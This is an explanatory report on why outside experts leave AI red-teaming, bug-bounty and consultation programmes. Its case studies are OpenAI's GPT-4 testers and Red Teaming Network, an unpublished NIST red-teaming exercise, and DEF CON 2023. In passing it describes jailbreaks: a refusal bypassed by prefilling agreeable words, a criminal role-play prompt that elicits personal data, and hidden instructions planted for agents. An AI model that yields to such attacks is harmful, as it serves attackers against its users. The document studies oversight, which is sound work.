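# Why outside experts stop contributing to AI red-teaming and consultation programmes

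## How outside experts take part in AI oversight, and the ways they stop

AI companies and governments learn about AI systems partly from people they do not employ. Before a chatbot's release, a biologist tries to get it to give dangerous laboratory advice. A security researcher reports a flaw that lets a stranger hijack somebody's AI agent, or a charity sends a ministry its comments on a draft rule. Outside experts, or contributors, are individuals or groups who test a system, report a flaw or comment on a rule for an organiser that does not employ them. The organiser is the company, agency or project that asks for the input and decides what to do with it.

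Oversight capacity is the ability of people outside a developer to find problems in AI systems or rules and get somebody to act on them. It depends on a fairly small group. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) observe in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that AI labs employ most of the people who can run expert evaluations at scale. Many of the rest do this work on the side and can stop doing it.

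### Red teams, bounties and consultations

Red teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or cause harm in order to find its weaknesses. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War the enemy was the Soviet Union, hence "red". The practice spread from the military to computer security, and from there to AI companies.

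In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six AI red-teaming exercises and found three types of team: handpicked specialists, crowds recruited through online work platforms or live events, and language models attacking themselves. The crowds had tight time limits and mostly went for whatever harm was easiest to produce. Specialists had looser limits and sometimes got versions of the model without its safety guardrails. A specialist who leaves is therefore probably harder to replace than a member of a crowd.

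Some companies hire outside firms to test their models. Amazon (2025) used Deloitte to test its Nova models for biological risks and a smaller company, Nemesys Insights, to test them for radiological and nuclear ones. Others recruit individuals. OpenAI (2023) invited chemists, lawyers, linguists and child-safety specialists, among others, to apply to its Red Teaming Network, and did not require experience with AI. Members would be paid for their time on projects, might give as little as five hours a year, and would work under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids contributors to talk about what they saw. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies reward some experts with prestige, free use of their models or job prospects instead of money.

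The work is partly clerical. OpenAI's external testers usually record each prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk rating and the reasons for the rating (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*). Staff then decide whether the answer breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They can also turn the prompts into automated tests for later models, so an expert's prompts can stay in use long after the expert has left. Testers of GPT-4o, a model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when replying, and OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and tests against this.

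A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies and government departments run them, often through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which *Bug Hunters' Perspectives* describes as marketplaces connecting programmes with hunters (*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), in full). Before paying, the organiser does triage, which means reading the reports and sorting real flaws from false ones. Hunters may also want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith, because probing a product can break its terms of use.

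Safety bounties pay outsiders for reporting harmful model behaviour. OpenAI (2026) opened a public one in March 2026. It covers, for example, text planted by an attacker that takes over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules. OpenAI accepts those only in private campaigns on particular harms. In July OpenAI (2026) doubled the top reward in its private campaign on biological risks to $50,000; participants apply for a place and sign an NDA. Anthropic and Google also run safety bounties, and *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* criticises all three companies' programmes as too narrow. Scope matters to contributors because they may work for weeks and earn nothing if their finding falls outside it.

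In a consultation, a public authority formally requests comments on a planned rule or policy. Over 97% of the mostly rich countries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) require public consultation on at least some laws and regulations, according to the OECD's *Regulating for people*. Businesses, trade associations, charities, academics and private citizens reply, generally without pay, in the hope of getting a better rule or at least an answer. Individuals and small firms have fewer resources for this than organised interest groups do, so when contributors drop out, those who remain may well be the ones with the largest staffs.

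### Withdrawal, lapse, removal and closure

A contribution can end in four ways. In a withdrawal, the contributor leaves openly, as the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders did when it quit the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In a lapse, the contributor stops silently. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), a study of 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, found that researchers tend to turn to newly launched programmes, which they can do without resigning from the old one. In a removal, the organiser drops the contributor, as OpenAI did with Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before its release. In a closure, the programme shuts, as when the maintainers of curl, a free tool for transferring data, ended their bounty.

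Only withdrawal and lapse are the contributor's choice. Suppose a company stops calling half of its testers and participation falls by half. Someone who attributes the drop to discontent might recommend better pay or more considerate emails, but neither would bring back testers the company no longer calls.

The ways experts stop are hard to tell apart in practice. OpenAI warned applicants to its network that it would not contact every member for every project and would favour new perspectives in later rounds. A member who tested only one model may therefore still belong to the network, but from outside this looks the same as a lapse. Participation can also end for good reasons. Meta has hired a number of its bounty hunters into its own security and engineering teams, and it has closed some specialised bounty tracks after they helped it minimise whole classes of bugs.

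Programmes can also close partially or temporarily. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty. OpenAI set an end date of July 27, 2026 for testing GPT-5.5 in its biology bounty. Contributors lost very little when that round ended, because the campaign continued with the next model and past applicants did not have to reapply.

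The public also hears more about withdrawals than lapses, because experts who withdraw make a statement and usually give a reason, while those who let their involvement lapse leave at most an unanswered email. Lapses are probably much more common, though nobody has the numbers, and the best-documented departures may be a poor guide to them.

### Retention and its two denominators

Retention is the share of contributors who take part again when they have the chance. Suppose 100 people tested a company's models last year. This year the company invites 60 of them, and 45 take part. Retention is 75% among those invited but 45% across the whole pool. Of the 55 people missing, 15 declined and 40 were never invited.

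The first figure measures willingness to return, and the second measures how much of last year's experience the company still has. Both are useful, but a retention rate means little without its denominator. The 75% may also overstate testers' willingness, because the organiser probably invited those who did well and got on with the staff. If the company had also asked the other 40, the rate for all 100 could have been anywhere from 45% (if none accepted) to 85% (if all did).

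Kennedy and colleagues describe a public exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers picked their red team for the next event from the 30 highest scorers. Even if all 30 had come, under 7% of the original pool would have returned, and we could not infer from that whether the other 427 had lost interest.

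Most bounties and consultations issue no invitations, and anyone can come back at any time, so the dropout rate depends on who counts as a contributor. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025) found that the vast majority of new researchers never find a product bug. It is unclear whether someone who files one invalid report and doesn't return is a lost contributor or was never a contributor at all.

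It is also unclear whether researchers who disappear from one programme have moved to another or stopped altogether. The same study found that only a few researchers moved between the programmes it compared, probably because the programmes cover different software. This is slightly at odds with the drift towards new programmes on HackerOne ten years ago.

No AI company appears to publish retention figures for its outside testers. Bounty organisers publish totals instead. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports a record of over $17 million in rewards for the year, and the German technology site heise online reported that 143 researchers shared more than $3.5 million of that in the cloud programme. Meta counts more than 1,400 rewarded researchers over 15 years. Because Meta's count is cumulative, it doesn't fall when researchers leave, and it counts someone who was paid once the same as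 someone who stayed for a decade. Calculating a retention rate for Google's cloud programme would require knowing how many of the previous year's researchers were among the 143.

Even less information is published about red teams. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for disclosing the details of an exercise, and organisers usually published the costs of crowd testing but not of specialist teams. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) suggest in *Organization Matters* that one reason results go unpublished is that they can damage an organisation's reputation. NDAs also keep many testers quiet.

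Researchers have not filled the gap. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) sorts earlier manual red-teaming work by, among other things, the testers' expertise and their number (under 100, 100 to 999, 1,000 or more), but a headcount from one exercise cannot show who came back for the next. *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* criticises bounty research for commonly relying on the programmes' own records of reports and payments, and people who have stopped no longer add to those records.

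### Consultation fatigue: overload and futility

Consultation fatigue is a falling willingness or ability to respond, caused by too many requests or by requests that seem to change nothing. These are largely different conditions that both result in people not responding. Reed (2008) mentions both in one sentence of *Stakeholder participation for environmental management*, a review of research on public participation in environmental decisions, noting that organisers ask people to take part increasingly often and that people see that taking part brings them little reward or influence. The OECD also groups asking too often, asking for too much and showing no results under one heading.

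The first condition is overload. A charity with two policy staff might receive six requests in a month and answer only two, even if it thinks all six are worthwhile. The remedy is to send fewer or shorter requests, or to have several authorities share one. Canada, for example, tries to consolidate its consultations with Indigenous communities for this reason. Participants at an OECD conference noted that parliamentary committees often consult the same experts that ministries already have, which tires the experts and brings in little that is new.

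The second is futility, where the contributor has time to reply but has concluded that replying makes no difference, and would ignore a request even if it were the only one that year. Shorter forms will not help. The organiser has to show what it did with the last batch of comments, or stop asking when it has already made up its mind, as the conference participants also advised. Only 33% of OECD countries give direct feedback to the people they consult, according to the OECD's *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required* (2025).

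Reducing contributors' workload can make them feel more ignored, and vice versa. An extra round of consultation before officials have settled on a draft gives contributors more chance to change something, but it also gives them another document to answer. Holding fewer consultations helps those who are overloaded, but people who already suspect that nobody is listening may take it as confirmation. It therefore matters which problem organisers are facing, and they cannot tell from a falling response rate.

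### Six rival explanations

Why do contributors stop, when the choice is theirs? Six explanations come up repeatedly, and the cases that follow test them:

1. No feedback. Feedback means telling contributors what the organiser did with their input, and why. Without it, they cannot tell whether the effort was worth repeating.
2. No influence. The organiser ignores the input, or had decided before asking.
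3. Poor pay. The reward does not cover the time, or another programme offers more.
4. Legal or contractual limits. An NDA stops contributors from publishing or discussing their findings, or they fear a lawsuit or a ban.
5. Distress. Red teamers may have to think like a trafficker or a harasser and then read what the model produces. Gillespie and colleagues draw a parallel with social media moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder, but concede that there is little empirical research on red teamers themselves.
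6. Overload. Contributors get more requests than they can handle.

These can combine. For example, good pay might make up for an NDA, and someone already overloaded will probably first drop the organiser who never writes back.

Feedback and influence are the hardest pair to separate. A tester whose prompts end up in a company's automated tests has had influence but may never hear about it. Contributors can also get feedback without influence, as when a ministry publishes a careful, point-by-point rejection of every comment. If feedback alone is enough to bring people back, the fix is easy. If they want influence, the organiser has to give up some control over the outcome, which is much more to ask. Contributors often cannot tell which of the two they are missing because, as Gillespie and colleagues point out, it is unclear how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed by companies.

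## OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 and the network that followed

Nathan Labenz spent two months in 2022 testing GPT-4 for OpenAI, asked what the company planned to do about the problems he was finding, and lost his place on the red team. His company, Waymark, makes video advertisements with AI, and OpenAI gave it early access in August 2022 because Waymark had given useful feedback as a customer. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public the following March.

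Labenz told the story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He told it first in an essay, *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023), and at greater length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that runs a podcast. Labenz is the only source for what either side said in his conversations with OpenAI, including its reason for removing him. He kept the people involved anonymous, and he admits that he has replayed one key conversation so often that his memory of it may be a little off.

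### Two months on the red team, and a removal

In a customer interview, OpenAI staff asked Labenz whether the new model might be useful in knowledge work. He told them he already preferred it to seeing a doctor. He thought they underestimated what they had built, so he asked to join a safety review. They invited him to the red team's chat channel.

Labenz counted about 30 participants and thought half of them were engaged. The participants were accomplished in their own fields, but most were not very good at prompting, and in 2022 a badly worded prompt could hide much of what a model could do. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3. Labenz answered such posts with better prompts. He says OpenAI's staff seldom did this and gave the testers little direction, coaching or feedback. For a while he wrote half of the posts in the testers' channel himself. If he is right, OpenAI was losing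 information before anyone left, because a tester who can't get a model to perform will tend to report that it is harmless.

He worked 80 hours a week and took no money. He heard that other testers got $100 an hour, possibly up to a cap, but nobody at OpenAI brought up payment and he never asked. Two months at that pace is about 700 hours, which would come to about $70,000 at $100 an hour with no cap.

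The testers began with a version that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, and it would help with anything. When Labenz played an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave him names. He asked whether OpenAI would release the model in this state, and staff said no. He then asked what conditions it would have to meet before release, and how the company planned to control the more powerful models that would follow. Staff wouldn't share any release conditions, and said they had a plan for later models but couldn't discuss it.

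Later the testers got a version that OpenAI expected to refuse unsafe requests. It refused when Labenz asked how to kill as many people as possible, but complied when he began its answer with a few agreeable words. Staff wrote back that they couldn't reproduce the failure, so he sent screenshots. Labenz still supported releasing GPT-4, which he thought too weak to do catastrophic harm, but he worried that OpenAI's models seemed to be improving much faster than its means of controlling them.

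He told the staff that they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he felt he had to tell someone else. They neither encouraged nor forbade it. He described the model to a few friends in AI safety, who advised him to approach the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI and to avoid the press. The board member he reached had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. The member promised to look into his concerns.

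Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team invited him to a video call and removed him from the team. They said this was because he had been talking to people outside OpenAI. A fellow tester he had consulted had told them. The board member then wrote that she had heard he was "guilty of indiscretions" and would handle the matter internally.

OpenAI had some reasons for secrecy besides avoiding embarrassment. Two years later, Ahmad and colleagues warned that red teaming can spread dangerous techniques, and that testers with outside interests may get an unfair head start in business or research. Labenz had his own business and had described an unreleased product to several outsiders. As he understood it, the tester who reported him feared that news of such a capable model would speed up the race to build the next one. Still, he had taken his questions to the staff first and warned them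 that he might go to someone above them. A board member is not really an outsider, and the programme seems to have had no way for testers to raise concerns about the programme itself.

Labenz kept working until OpenAI removed him, although he had no pay, little feedback and no sign that anyone was acting on his reports. If those conditions are what make experts stop, he should have stopped early. He was an unusual tester, because he was able to drop everything else, and he writes that early access to a powerful model is thrilling. But his case is poor evidence that silence drives people away, since he responded to it by escalating.

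Labenz kept contributing after his removal. In one prompt he had filed, he told GPT-4 to pose as a criminal and trick someone into revealing sensitive information such as their mother's maiden name. Whenever OpenAI updated the model, he ran the prompt again and emailed the company to say it still worked. OpenAI thanked him politely. GPT-4 Turbo, released in November 2023, refused the blunt version of the prompt but not a subtler one. Labenz never learned whether OpenAI had used his original report.

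Labenz also came to think much better of the company. Weeks after his removal, OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the weaker GPT-3.5, and he found its safeguards far more effective than those he had tested. He wrote to OpenAI to say so, and later urged its staff to tell testers more, because knowing so little might radicalise some of them and would be bad for their mental health. The staff answered that they had learned a lot and would do some things differently. In July 2023 OpenAI and other developers promised the White House that they would allow independent testing of their models, which Labenz had argued for in his red-team report. He concluded that he had seen one very early moment in the work on GPT-4, as OpenAI had told him. His commercial position may have influenced this praise, which dates from late 2023. He says he had kept quiet for a year partly because OpenAI featured Waymark on its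 website and he didn't want to damage the relationship.

### What other GPT-4 testers told the *Financial Times*

A month after GPT-4's release, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of its testers for *OpenAI's red team* in the *Financial Times*, including Labenz, whom she does not quote. Many of the others thought OpenAI had assessed the model's safety rigorously. Maarten Sap, who studies toxic language at Carnegie Mellon University, said OpenAI had done "a pretty darn good job" of removing overt toxicity. Lauren Kahn, a national security researcher, found that the model's answers became considerably safer over the months she tested it.

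Some of them could also see what their work had changed. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering, got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon. With access to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, the model also found a place to make the compound. According to Murgia, the findings allowed OpenAI to block such answers before the release. Roya Pakzad, a human rights researcher who tested the model in English and Farsi, saw less change and still found overt stereotypes about marginalised communities in later versions.

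The interviews make Labenz's remark about engagement look a little unfair. Testers spent between 10 and 40 hours each over several months, and most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Labenz worked at least 17 times as long. A professor who works 40 hours over several months will post in a chat channel only now and then, and would probably look disengaged to someone who is there 80 hours a week.

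The two accounts also cover different periods. Testing lasted about six months, and Labenz was there for two of them, near the start. OpenAI counts more than 50 experts in the system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), so his 30 were probably the people in the channel while he was there.

The interviews provide little evidence about Labenz's central complaint, which was how OpenAI treated its testers. The testers were mostly judging the model and its safeguards, and they could have thought OpenAI did a rigorous job even if it never replied to them. Murgia does not report whether the others had asked about release conditions, whether anyone told them what became of their findings, or whether they would take part again.

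### The Red Teaming Network

Until then, OpenAI had put together a new group of experts before each major release. Later in 2023 it began recruiting a standing pool of paid testers, the Red Teaming Network. It wanted people with proven expertise in a relevant field, an interest in AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also gave weight to geographic diversity and fluency in more than one language.

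Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might reopen them in the near future, but its page still listed them as closed in November 2026.

The network fixed some of the problems Labenz had complained about. OpenAI would pay for every project, so nobody would have to learn the going rate second-hand. It also invited members to discuss red-teaming practices and findings with one another between projects. This gives a worried tester somebody to consult inside the programme, although Labenz also had colleagues in a chat channel, and one of them reported him.

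Guidance seems to have improved as well. Ahmad and colleagues treat instructions as a critical part of red-teaming campaigns. Testers might get a description of the model's known abilities and safeguards, a list of priority risks, and directions for using the test interface and writing up results. Instructions for exploratory work stay open-ended.

By the time OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, the work had become much more organised. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes four phases between March and June, with 10, 30, 65 and 65 testers. The first group got early versions of the model, the second got versions with early safeguards, and the last used the voice feature in the iPhone app as a customer would. The phases had 170 places in total, but OpenAI reports "more than 100" testers, so many of them probably took part in more than one phase. Those who stayed could see the safeguards change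 between phases, which gave them some feedback even if nobody wrote to them.

OpenAI has also made public part of the answer it refused to give Labenz in 2022, when staff treated its conditions for release as secret. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, it rates each model's risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) states that the company could deploy a model only if the rating was "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place.

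The call for applicants also mentions no way to raise a concern above the team that runs the tests, and no commitment to tell members what happened to their findings. It says the work may stay confidential indefinitely. Labenz expected OpenAI's public promises to stop it from again removing someone for carefully escalating a concern, but nothing in the call protects a member who does so.

### Pay, feedback and the right to publish

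OpenAI has since published more about how it treats outside testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend "fair compensation", mental health support and informed consent to protect testers from the psychological harm of working with disturbing material, but they do not specify a rate of pay. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers all its third-party assessors either money or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline payment on principle. The third-party assessors include organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate whole areas of risk. OpenAI distinguishes their work from red teaming, so its statement does not show what an individual red teamer earns today.

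Ahmad and colleagues do not include reporting back to testers among the four steps of a campaign. The steps are choosing the testers, choosing which versions of the model they will see, giving them tools and instructions, and turning their data into evaluations. They acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what counts as safe behaviour, which seems like a good reason to explain decisions to the people who filed the reports.

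Testers can learn how OpenAI handled some of the problems they found from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. For example, a tester who had noticed GPT-4o imitating a user's voice could read in the card that OpenAI had built a classifier to block this. The tester would still not know whether their report had contributed. Someone whose finding is missing from the card can't tell whether OpenAI rejected it, fixed it quietly or never read it. Labenz was in this position with his prompt about the criminal.

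OpenAI has given outside experts proper feedback at least once. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, it estimated how dangerous they could become if a malicious user retrained them. It asked outside assessors to review its methods, and over several weeks they sent back structured recommendations. Some of these changed the final procedure, and OpenAI recorded which ones it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Giving this kind of feedback is easier with a few assessors and a list of recommendations than with a hundred testers who each submit dozens of prompts. Still, a reply of a sentence or two would have been enough for the prompt that Labenz resubmitted after every update.

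OpenAI keeps the most control over publication. Its third-party assessors sign NDAs, and it reviews and approves what they publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published work on OpenAI's models after such a review. A clause in the contract excerpts OpenAI released in 2025 lets assessors use their results in non-commercial research if they leave out confidential information and get written approval.

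Confidential information includes anything a model produced before its public release. The clause also covers "versions and snapshots" that the public never gets, such as an early model without safeguards, so the release would not free an assessor to publish what that model did. Another, looser excerpt lifts the restriction on most information after two years and allows non-commercial publication of results from the released version without approval. Under those terms, an assessor could wait for the launch, check whether a flaw found earlier was still there, and publish if it was.

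Academics' careers depend on publishing, so this probably affects whether they come back. A researcher who can never write about the 40 hours they spent testing has less reason to offer another 40 than a consultant who bills for the time. In one of the excerpts, the contract's terms are confidential, which may help explain why so little is known about what testers agree to.

### Counting the names that recur

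OpenAI thanks many of its testers by name, so readers can roughly estimate retention. It named 41 people for GPT-4, 97 for GPT-4o and 33 for deep research, a tool released in February 2025 that browses the web and writes reports.

| Earlier list | Later list | Names on both | Share of earlier list | Share of later list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (41) | GPT-4o (97) | 2 | 5% | 2% |
| GPT-4 (41) | Deep research (33) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
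| GPT-4o (97) | Deep research (33) | 25 | 26% | 76% |

Only two people, Ciel Qi and Sara Kingsley, are on both the GPT-4 and GPT-4o lists. Almost everyone in the GPT-4 group was gone from the published lists by 2024. By contrast, three quarters of the people who tested deep research had already tested GPT-4o.

The 26% is low mostly because OpenAI named only 33 testers for deep research, so at most 34% of the GPT-4o group could have reappeared. About three quarters of those 33 testers came from the GPT-4o group.

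The network may have fixed OpenAI's retention problem, since it came between the first list and the second, but the shorter time between later tests could also explain the change. The *GPT-4o System Card* lists 26 fields of expertise among the testers, the same ones in the same order as OpenAI's call for network members. So the GPT-4o testers probably came largely from the network, and a standing pool is meant to make it easy to call the same people again. But about a year passed between the end of testing for GPT-4 and the start for GPT-4o, while deep research came out only eight months after testing for GPT-4o had finished.

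OpenAI may never have asked the 39 people from the GPT-4 list who did not reappear, so their absence does not show that they chose to leave. It had announced that it would favour new perspectives, and it needed different people for a model that speaks. For GPT-4 it had given priority to subjects such as natural science and cybersecurity, and its testers lived mostly in the United States and Europe. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African among them, according to Murgia. The GPT-4o testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages. Recruiting that widely would produce a list of mostly new names even if every former tester had been willing to return.

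Discontent is also a poor predictor of who reappeared. If people had left because they thought OpenAI careless, satisfied testers should have been more likely to reappear. Of the 14 interviewees Murgia lists, OpenAI named only Kingsley again for GPT-4o. Sap, Kahn and White are missing, as is Labenz.

The lists are also incomplete. OpenAI worked with more than 50 experts on GPT-4 and more than 100 on GPT-4o, so it left some people out, perhaps at their own request. Former testers may have worked on other models, such as the image generator DALL-E 3. Others may have kept testing through METR or Apollo Research, which OpenAI credits only as organisations. Nor does being listed show that a tester's involvement ended well, since OpenAI thanked Labenz among the GPT-4 testers after removing him.

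The number of places may also have fallen because OpenAI needs fewer people for some kinds of work. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes training one model to attack another, which produces far more attacks than human testers can, though automated attackers have tended to repeat themselves. OpenAI also saves work by reusing old prompts, as when it tested deep research on the hardest examples from the red teaming of an earlier model, o3-mini. Ahmad and colleagues expect automation to leave human testers with the most valuable work, and expect judging the risks of more capable models to take more knowledge. If they are right, OpenAI will call on fewer people and find each of them harder to replace.

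### A tester who came back

Torin van den Bulk is one of the 25 people OpenAI named for both GPT-4o and deep research. His employer, the security firm ControlPlane, reports in its case study *OpenAI* that he also tested o3-mini and Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf. ControlPlane links his work to the Red Teaming Network. His tests included planting hidden instructions for agents to follow and attacking GPT-4o with synthetic voices.

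The case study is an advertisement for ControlPlane, which sells AI security services and ends the page with an invitation to get in touch. It credits external red teaming with improvements such as the one to Operator's monitor for planted instructions, which went from catching 79% of attacks in a test set to 99%. The figures come from OpenAI's public system cards and reflect the work of many people. ControlPlane does not say which of the fixes came from van den Bulk's reports, or whether OpenAI ever told him.

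It also doesn't explain why he kept returning. Pay and interest in the work are both plausible reasons, but his employer, a security firm, also benefits in a way most testers' employers do not, because it can show clients a credit in OpenAI's system cards. A human rights researcher or a chemist gains much less from the same credit. If such benefits affect who stays, OpenAI's experienced testers will increasingly be people with something to sell, despite its rule against conflicts of interest. Checking this would start with the employers of the other 24, but OpenAI lists only the testers' names.

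## The US government red-teaming exercise whose report was never published

In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run with NIST, the US standards agency. The report on what they found was never published. A public agency has fewer reasons for secrecy than OpenAI, which has testers sign NDAs to protect its products.

Most of what outsiders know about the exercise comes from an August 2025 WIRED investigation, which The Decoder summarised in *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The organisers have also published a short description of it, and one of the testers has blogged about it.

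### Two days in Arlington

The exercise took place in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. Humane Intelligence ran it shortly after its open online exercise with NIST. The red team, picked from the top 30 scorers online, worked in two groups. WIRED's higher count of about 40 people may include organisers or company staff, but Kennedy and colleagues don't explain the difference.

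Four companies had applied to have their systems tested. According to The Decoder, the targets included Meta's language model Llama, the AI platform Anote, a video avatar generator from Synthesia, and a security product from Robust Intelligence, which Cisco now owns. Company representatives attended the exercise.

The testers were asked to make the systems fail and to judge whether AI 600-1, NIST's list of generative AI risks, was useful as a guide for red teaming. NIST had published the final version of the list earlier that year.

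The testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Some of the systems disclosed personal data, helped with cyberattacks or gave information about joining terrorist groups. The testers also found some of NIST's risk categories too vague to apply. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how serious each method was, how reliably it worked or how many the companies have since fixed.

In *Red Teaming 2*, one tester, a humanities PhD who blogs on a Williams College site, called the exercise an "amazing experience". The blogger talked with people from NIST, the White House and several AI developers, and learned far more than expected about how hard it is to keep these tools safe. The blogger saw it as a real change that developers now had to worry about someone with a humanities doctorate breaking their model.

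### Why the report stayed private

The same blogger wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers had written a report "documenting the vulnerabilities and exploits we deployed" and that nobody had published it. The blogger notes that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to the presidency, and tells readers to "draw your own conclusions".

Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings stayed private to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. If they are right, someone held the report back in anticipation, and Trump's officials need not have ordered it. A former NIST employee compared the situation to the suppression of research on tobacco and climate change, but said it had been "very difficult" to release such studies even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of president was only part of the explanation.

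One anonymous participant suspected that the problem was political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in stopping AI from helping people build weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment, so the political explanation comes only from people WIRED did not name.

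In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of red teaming and for removing terms such as "misinformation" from NIST's risk framework. If the objection was political, it was probably to the categories of harm the testers used, not to the testing.

Security concerns could also have kept the report from being published, since it described working attacks on real products. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, warn that publishing a flaw before it is fixed can help attackers, and that compulsory disclosure may lead organisations to run easier tests. But security concerns would justify delaying or redacting the report, not withholding it for years, and The Decoder mentions nobody who gave them as the reason.

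The report does not appear to have come out since. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work at Humane Intelligence, described the exercise in a paper for the same conference a year later. They do not say how many failures there were or name the companies. They name NIST as their partner in the online round but call the partner in Arlington "undisclosed", which suggests they still didn't feel free to discuss it.

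### The report that NIST did publish

In November 2025 NIST published a different report that is easy to confuse with the missing one. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot evaluation of seven applications from five organisations. The online exercise had belonged to the same programme, which used harmless stand-ins for dangerous behaviour. For example, testers tried to make a chatbot reveal the endings of television series, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to get directions to places that do not exist and recipes that ignored a user's allergies.

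These subjects are unlikely to embarrass a politician. The report also does little to embarrass the companies, at least in its detailed examples. NIST (2025) calls the applications A, B and C and gives them red-teaming scores between 2.88 and 3.55 on a ten-point scale, where higher means riskier. So NIST was able to publish red-teaming results under the new administration, though these were much less likely to cause controversy than the unpublished report.

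NIST had promised to publish this report and to share all the pilot's evaluation data with the "participant community". *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024), which set out these commitments, defined participants as the teams that submitted applications. It covered red teamers under a separate heading and did not promise them anything.

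The red teamers instead got a set of slides, NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation*, which told them that the agency needed their insights and that the results "may inform guidelines, tools, measurement methods, and metrics". NIST did not offer to tell them whether the results had done so. The word "may" was at least honest, because NIST would not be breaking a promise if the results went unused. The testers in Arlington had more reason to expect a result, because they had written a report themselves.

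### DEF CON 2023

In August 2023, fourteen months before the Arlington exercise, Humane Intelligence helped to run a much larger one whose results were published. This was the Generative Red Team Challenge, organised with AI Village and SeedAI at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), a White House statement, called it the first public assessment of its kind.

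At the event, 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. They competed for points on 21 challenges. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* lists flaws they found, including discrimination against a job candidate because of caste and a reference to a nonexistent 28th amendment to the US Constitution.

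The organisers released the results in stages:

- **August 2023.** They published the participation figures within weeks. Crouse (2023), in *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, reported that they also shared data with the White House science office and the Congressional AI Caucus.
- **September 2023.** They planned to give researchers the prompts and the models' answers.
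- **2024.** They published a report and put a dataset of conversations on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. The plan had been to make the data public in August, but Singh and colleagues cite a version from June.

Humane Intelligence then used the dataset to set up a bounty programme on algorithmic bias, so the testers' conversations were still in use a year later.

Critics doubted how much the results meant. People trying to win points will produce far more failures than ordinary users do, so a count of failures is weak evidence of how often a model goes wrong in normal use. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* noted that the report did not claim to settle how common the problems were. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, compared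 the 2023 contest, which rewarded single prompts that produced a bad answer, with the 2024 follow-up, which required participants to show that a failure was statistically likely. CSET considered the change an improvement but still asked what red teaming measures.

Singh and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners and participants and observed three public events. They object that such events let the public test only systems that companies have already built. One security specialist told them that much of what people call AI red teaming is routine checking that companies should have done before release.

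The events may be better at teaching people about AI than at finding new flaws. An interviewee in the same study said they show people first-hand how easily a model can be made to say anything. One participant said many of her peers planned to go back to college and start their own generative AI projects. Another, a community college student, thought the systems would get safer as more people tested them, but that depended on what the companies did afterwards.

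### Who heard back

Feedback from a red-teaming exercise can go to the testers, the companies whose systems they tested, and the public.

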